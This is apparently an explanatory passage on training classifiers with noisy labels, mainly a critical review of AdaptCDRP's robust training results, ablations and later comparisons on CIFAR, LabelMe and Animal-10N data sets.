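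Their experiments used five clinical data sets, in which they treated the existing labels as correct and then changed some positive labels to negative. One data set, for predicting mortality, covers 20,334 patients. With 40% of the positive labels flipped, logistic regression gave these results on the training patients:

| Measure | Ignoring the noise | Correcting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 33.2% | 19.4% |
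| Regretful predictions | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Wrong predictions that look correct | 17.3% | 5.8% |

The correction is worth making because it removes two fifths of the errors and two thirds of the most dangerous kind. But 19.5% of the predictions still have a misleading verdict, and nobody can tell which ones. Nagaraj and colleagues call this a lottery of mistakes. At 5% noise the share falls to 2.2%, but any negative label could be a flipped positive one, so 52.2% of the patients might be affected.

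A corrected loss is right on average over all possible patterns of label errors, but the trainer has only one data set. Nagaraj and colleagues argue that training with such a loss in effect settles on the most likely pattern. If each of 100 labels independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the most likely pattern is that all of them are right, which has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

The same limit applies to the ball around the posterior. If the posterior correctly gives "car" a probability of 0.9 for each of 100 similar photographs, about ten of them show vans, and changing the radius can't identify which ten.

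A trainer can estimate which predictions are most likely to be wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues draw many plausible sets of true labels from the noise model, retrain the classifier on each, and record how often it misclassifies each person. On a data set of patients at risk of shock, with 20% label noise, they let the model abstain on the 40% of cases with the highest estimated risk of error. This reduced the error on the remaining cases by 6.6% compared with abstaining on the cases with the least certain predicted probabilities.

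Their method assumes that the noise model is correct, and they suggest assuming a higher noise rate when in doubt. A higher rate would not be enough for the vans photographed at dusk. If annotators call most of them cars and the noise model assumes a 10% error rate everywhere, nine in ten of the sampled labels for these photographs repeat the annotators' mistake, and the retrained classifiers all label the vans as cars.

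## Whether robust training improves accuracy

The most direct tests of a ball around an estimated true-label posterior used AdaptCDRP, which Guo and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2024. The method scored higher than its rivals on both simulated and human labels. It is harder to tell how much of this advantage comes from the radius, because AdaptCDRP also uses a second network, pseudo-labels and a filter.

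### The 2024 experiments

For the simulated tests, Guo and colleagues used the same groups of five annotators as in the radius sweep, with average error rates of about 20%, 35% and 50% and one label per image. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and selected models using held-out data with noisy labels. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

Four other data sets have human labels. CIFAR-10N has three labels per image. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, all three agree on 60% of the images, and the majority label is wrong on 9%. CIFAR-100N has one label per image, and 40% of the labels are wrong. In LabelMe, 59 people labelled 10,000 photographs, with about 2.5 labels per photograph. Animal-10N contains five pairs of animals that look alike, and about 8% of its labels are wrong.

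These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent. BayesianIDNT is an earlier method from the same group that estimates how each annotator's errors depend on the image:

| Average error rate | Majority vote | BayesianIDNT | AdaptCDRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.9 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| 35% | 76.1 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| 50% | 69.7 | 82.5 | 86.6 |

With one label per image, the majority vote is that label, so the second column shows the accuracy of ordinary training. Raising the label error rate from 20% to 50% lowers accuracy by 11 points for ordinary training and by only 1.5 for AdaptCDRP. Co-Teaching, which also trains two networks, scored 81.3% at the highest noise level.

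AdaptCDRP's lead is much smaller on human labels. On CIFAR-10N, it scored 88.3% and the next best method in the main comparison scored 87.2%. That comparison leaves out BayesianIDNT, which scored 87.8% in another table of the same paper and 88.2% in the group's earlier experiments. AdaptCDRP's lead over BayesianIDNT is therefore at most half a point.

### Adding robust training to an existing noise estimate

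Guo and colleagues also took the noise estimates of four other methods and used them in AdaptCDRP. TraceReg learns a transition matrix for each annotator while it trains the classifier. So do the two versions of GeoCrowdNet, a method from *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* (2023), which differ in the penalty they add to the loss. Each entry gives the accuracy of the original method and then of AdaptCDRP with its estimate:

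| Noise estimate | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 50% noise | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | LabelMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceReg | 80.7 → 87.7 | 67.9 → 85.8 | 82.9 → 88.4 | 47.7 → 52.2 | 80.3 → 83.1 | 83.1 → 83.8 |
| GeoCrowdNet (F) | 84.7 → 88.1 | 77.3 → 86.7 | 87.5 → 88.3 | 47.7 → 51.1 | 81.1 → 83.1 | 84.6 → 86.2 |
| GeoCrowdNet (W) | 83.8 → 87.9 | 64.6 → 83.5 | 87.4 → 87.8 | 47.5 → 52.0 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 81.6 → 83.3 |
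| BayesianIDNT | 86.5 → 87.7 | 82.5 → 84.4 | 87.8 → 88.3 | 51.1 → 53.1 | 81.2 → 83.8 | 83.0 → 84.1 |

Every pair improves, including those at 35% noise, but the rows measure different things. TraceReg trains a single classifier on the recorded labels, so its gain of 7 points at 20% noise includes the effects of the second network, the pseudo-labels and the filter. BayesianIDNT already has versions of all three. It trains two networks that supply each other's prior probabilities, and it keeps only the labels that pass a likelihood ratio test. Its gains, between 1.2 and 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and between 0.5 and 2.6 on the human labels, are therefore the better guide to the effect of the worst-case loss itself. This comparison is still imperfect because the two training procedures differ in other details.

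Three of BayesianIDNT's seven gains are smaller than their combined standard error. At 20% noise, for example, the gain is 1.2 points and the standard error is about 1.4. Only the gains on CIFAR-100N and Animal-10N are at least twice their standard error. However, all seven comparisons favour AdaptCDRP, which would be unlikely if the robust version made no difference. The clearest gain is on Animal-10N, from 81.2% to 83.8%, but the 83.8% figure may be a mistake, because the table gives the same mean and standard error for TraceReg's estimate on LabelMe.

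The starting scores are also uncertain. In the group's earlier experiments, with the same networks and noise recipe, BayesianIDNT scored 86.9% at 20% noise and 83.5% at 50%. Measured from those figures, the gains fall to 0.8 and 0.9 points. On LabelMe it had scored 84.9%, slightly more than it did with robust training in 2024. TraceReg's score at 20% noise fell by almost 3 points between the two papers. LabelMe is also a weak test because it has only 1,188 test images, so an accuracy near 84% has a standard error of about one point.

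A fair reading is that robust training adds one or two points to a method that already corrects labels well, and possibly less.

### How much the noise estimate matters

At 20% noise, the four noise estimates lead to almost the same final accuracy, between 87.7% and 88.1%, although the original methods were up to 6 points apart. A radius that protects against errors in the estimate should have this effect, but label correction could have it without a radius, because the posterior depends on the networks' predictions as well as on the transition probabilities. An inaccurate transition matrix does less damage when those predictions are good.

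The standard version of AdaptCDRP, which estimates the noise simply by counting how annotators labelled the low-loss examples, does as well as any of them at 20% noise. At 50% noise it reaches 86.6%, compared with 84.4% when it uses BayesianIDNT's estimates. It leads BayesianIDNT itself by 4.1 points at this noise level. Switching to AdaptCDRP's training while keeping BayesianIDNT's noise estimates accounts for 1.9 of those points, and then switching to simple counts accounts for the other 2.2. The gain from simple counts is surprising, since counts from low-loss examples tend to understate the noise.

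Simple counting did worse with 200 annotators. If every image has one label, each annotator labels only about 225 of the 45,000 training images, which is very little data for estimating a table of 100 transition probabilities. At average label error rates of about 26%, 34% and 42%, accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.0% with counting, and between 89.3% and 91.0% when Guo and colleagues added GeoCrowdNet's penalties. This difference of 4 or 5 points from the estimation method is more than the worst-case loss plausibly contributes. A radius chosen for five annotators also might not compensate for the poorer estimates with 200.

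### More labels for each image

Paying for more labels is an alternative to a more elaborate training method. Guo and colleagues simulated 30 annotators and varied the number of labels per image on CIFAR-10:

| Labels per image | Majority vote, low noise | AdaptCDRP, low noise | Majority vote, high noise | AdaptCDRP, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 | 86.6 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 88.8 | 74.3 | 88.4 |
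| 5 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 77.9 | 88.6 |
| 9 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 80.9 | 88.8 |

The first row matches the results for five annotators exactly, so it probably comes from that experiment. If so, the step from one label to three also changes the number of annotators.

With low noise, having nine labels per image reduces AdaptCDRP's advantage to less than a percentage point. With high noise, AdaptCDRP does better with one label than majority voting does with nine. Dawid and Skene's method, which weights annotators by their estimated reliability, reached 81.1% accuracy with nine labels at high noise, so better weighting alone did not match AdaptCDRP. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the radius because, unlike AdaptCDRP, majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method both train one network on a fixed set of labels.

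### Doing better than correct labels

On CIFAR-100 with 20% label noise, AdaptCDRP reached 60.2% accuracy, while the same type of network trained on the correct labels reached 58.8%. Repairing every label perfectly and then training in the ordinary way could be expected to reach only 58.8%, so something in AdaptCDRP other than label repair improves accuracy.

The results on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. Training on correct labels gave 88.6% accuracy. AdaptCDRP slightly exceeded that with five labels per image, even at high noise, and exceeded it by up to 2.4 percentage points with 200 annotators and GeoCrowdNet's penalties.

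The radius is probably not the main cause. In the group's earlier experiments, BayesianIDNT scored 59.8% on the same CIFAR-100 task without a worst-case loss, so it too beat training on correct labels. A second network is not enough by itself, since Co-Teaching scored 53.3% there. BayesianIDNT and AdaptCDRP both repeatedly replace labels with ones inferred from two networks, which may regularise training. The worst-case loss could add to this effect, because it discourages overconfidence whether or not labels are wrong. For example, finite flip costs slightly improved robust logistic regression on data without added errors.

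Running AdaptCDRP on correct labels would separate the two kinds of gain. If it reached 62% on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.2% on noisy labels, the noise would still be lowering its accuracy by almost 2 points, whereas a result of 60.2% would mean that the noise had no effect on accuracy. Shi and colleagues ran this kind of control for their margin term and found that the term did not reduce accuracy when all the labels were correct. They also added the term to five methods, leaving the rest of each method unchanged, and it improved accuracy in every combination of method and data set they tested, by up to 3.39 points. This is good evidence for their term, but the term gives less weight to doubtful labels and involves no worst case over labels.

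### Published and missing ablations

Guo and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or vary one part of a method to measure what it contributes. They varied the radius, the length of the warm-up, the number of annotators, the number of labels per image and the noise estimate. They plotted the accuracy of the pseudo-labels during training, but they did not plot the share of images that received one.

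The warm-up results suggest that AdaptCDRP could score higher. Its two networks train on the noisy labels for 30 epochs before label correction begins, and Guo and colleagues observed that the networks overfit during this stage when the noise is high. Accuracy rose steadily once the main training started.

Several useful tests are missing:

- ordinary cross-entropy on the same pseudo-labels, with both networks and the filter unchanged
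- one network in place of two
- the full posterior in place of filtered hard labels
- a fixed multiplier in place of the one that adapts during training

The radius sweep comes closest to the first test, since accuracy was lower near a radius of zero. But the sweep covers only AdaptCDRP with its standard noise estimate, and clipping the predicted probabilities makes it unclear how the radius produced that change.

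Unequal tuning may also explain some of the gains. Herde and colleagues list the study among those that used default settings for competing methods, without a systematic search, but examined the settings of their own method separately. Some of the competing methods need tuning. *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* searched over several values to set GeoCrowdNet's penalty strength and learning rate, so default settings may have lowered GeoCrowdNet's score. The study's main table also copies the scores of eight of its 14 comparison methods from the same group's earlier paper. This is reasonable when the set-up is identical, but the shifts in TraceReg and BayesianIDNT show that a rerun can change a score by as much as the effect in question.

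### Results since 2024

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have rerun AdaptCDRP under its original conditions, so its current standing has to be judged from other methods' results with the same networks and labels. Two comparisons come close to matching those conditions.

The first is on CIFAR-100N with ResNet-34. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), plain cross-entropy scored 49.7% and generalised cross-entropy, a loss between cross-entropy and absolute error, scored 51.6%. The four versions of AdaptCDRP in the paired table scored between 51.1% and 53.1%, so a single network trained with generalised cross-entropy did about as well as the weaker versions. The training recipes probably differ, because plain cross-entropy in that paper also beat TraceReg and both versions of GeoCrowdNet by about 2 points. Methods designed for several annotators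 also have less information to use when each image has only one label.

The second is on Animal-10N, where AdaptCDRP scored 83.1% with VGG-19, an older type of network, and 83.8% with BayesianIDNT's noise estimate. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports 84.3%, with what appears to be the same network, for a method that assesses the recorded label and the network's prediction separately. AdaptCDRP is probably no longer the best method on this data set, although the lead is small, at about one point on 5,000 test images. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* also reports that several methods with strong results on artificial noise did worse on Animal-10N, and suggests that their developers may have tuned them to artificial errors. AdaptCDRP's gains were also largest on simulated labels.

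Other recent scores on these data sets are higher but not comparable. The same 2026 method reached 96.4% on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, which is easier to handle than errors that depend on the image. Zhu and colleagues' high scores on CIFAR-10N came from DINOv2 features. CIFAR-10N itself includes five sets of labels with noise rates from 9% to 40%, and AdaptCDRP used all three human labels for each image. There seems to be no later result to compare with AdaptCDRP's on the simulated test with five annotators at 50% noise, where its lead was largest.
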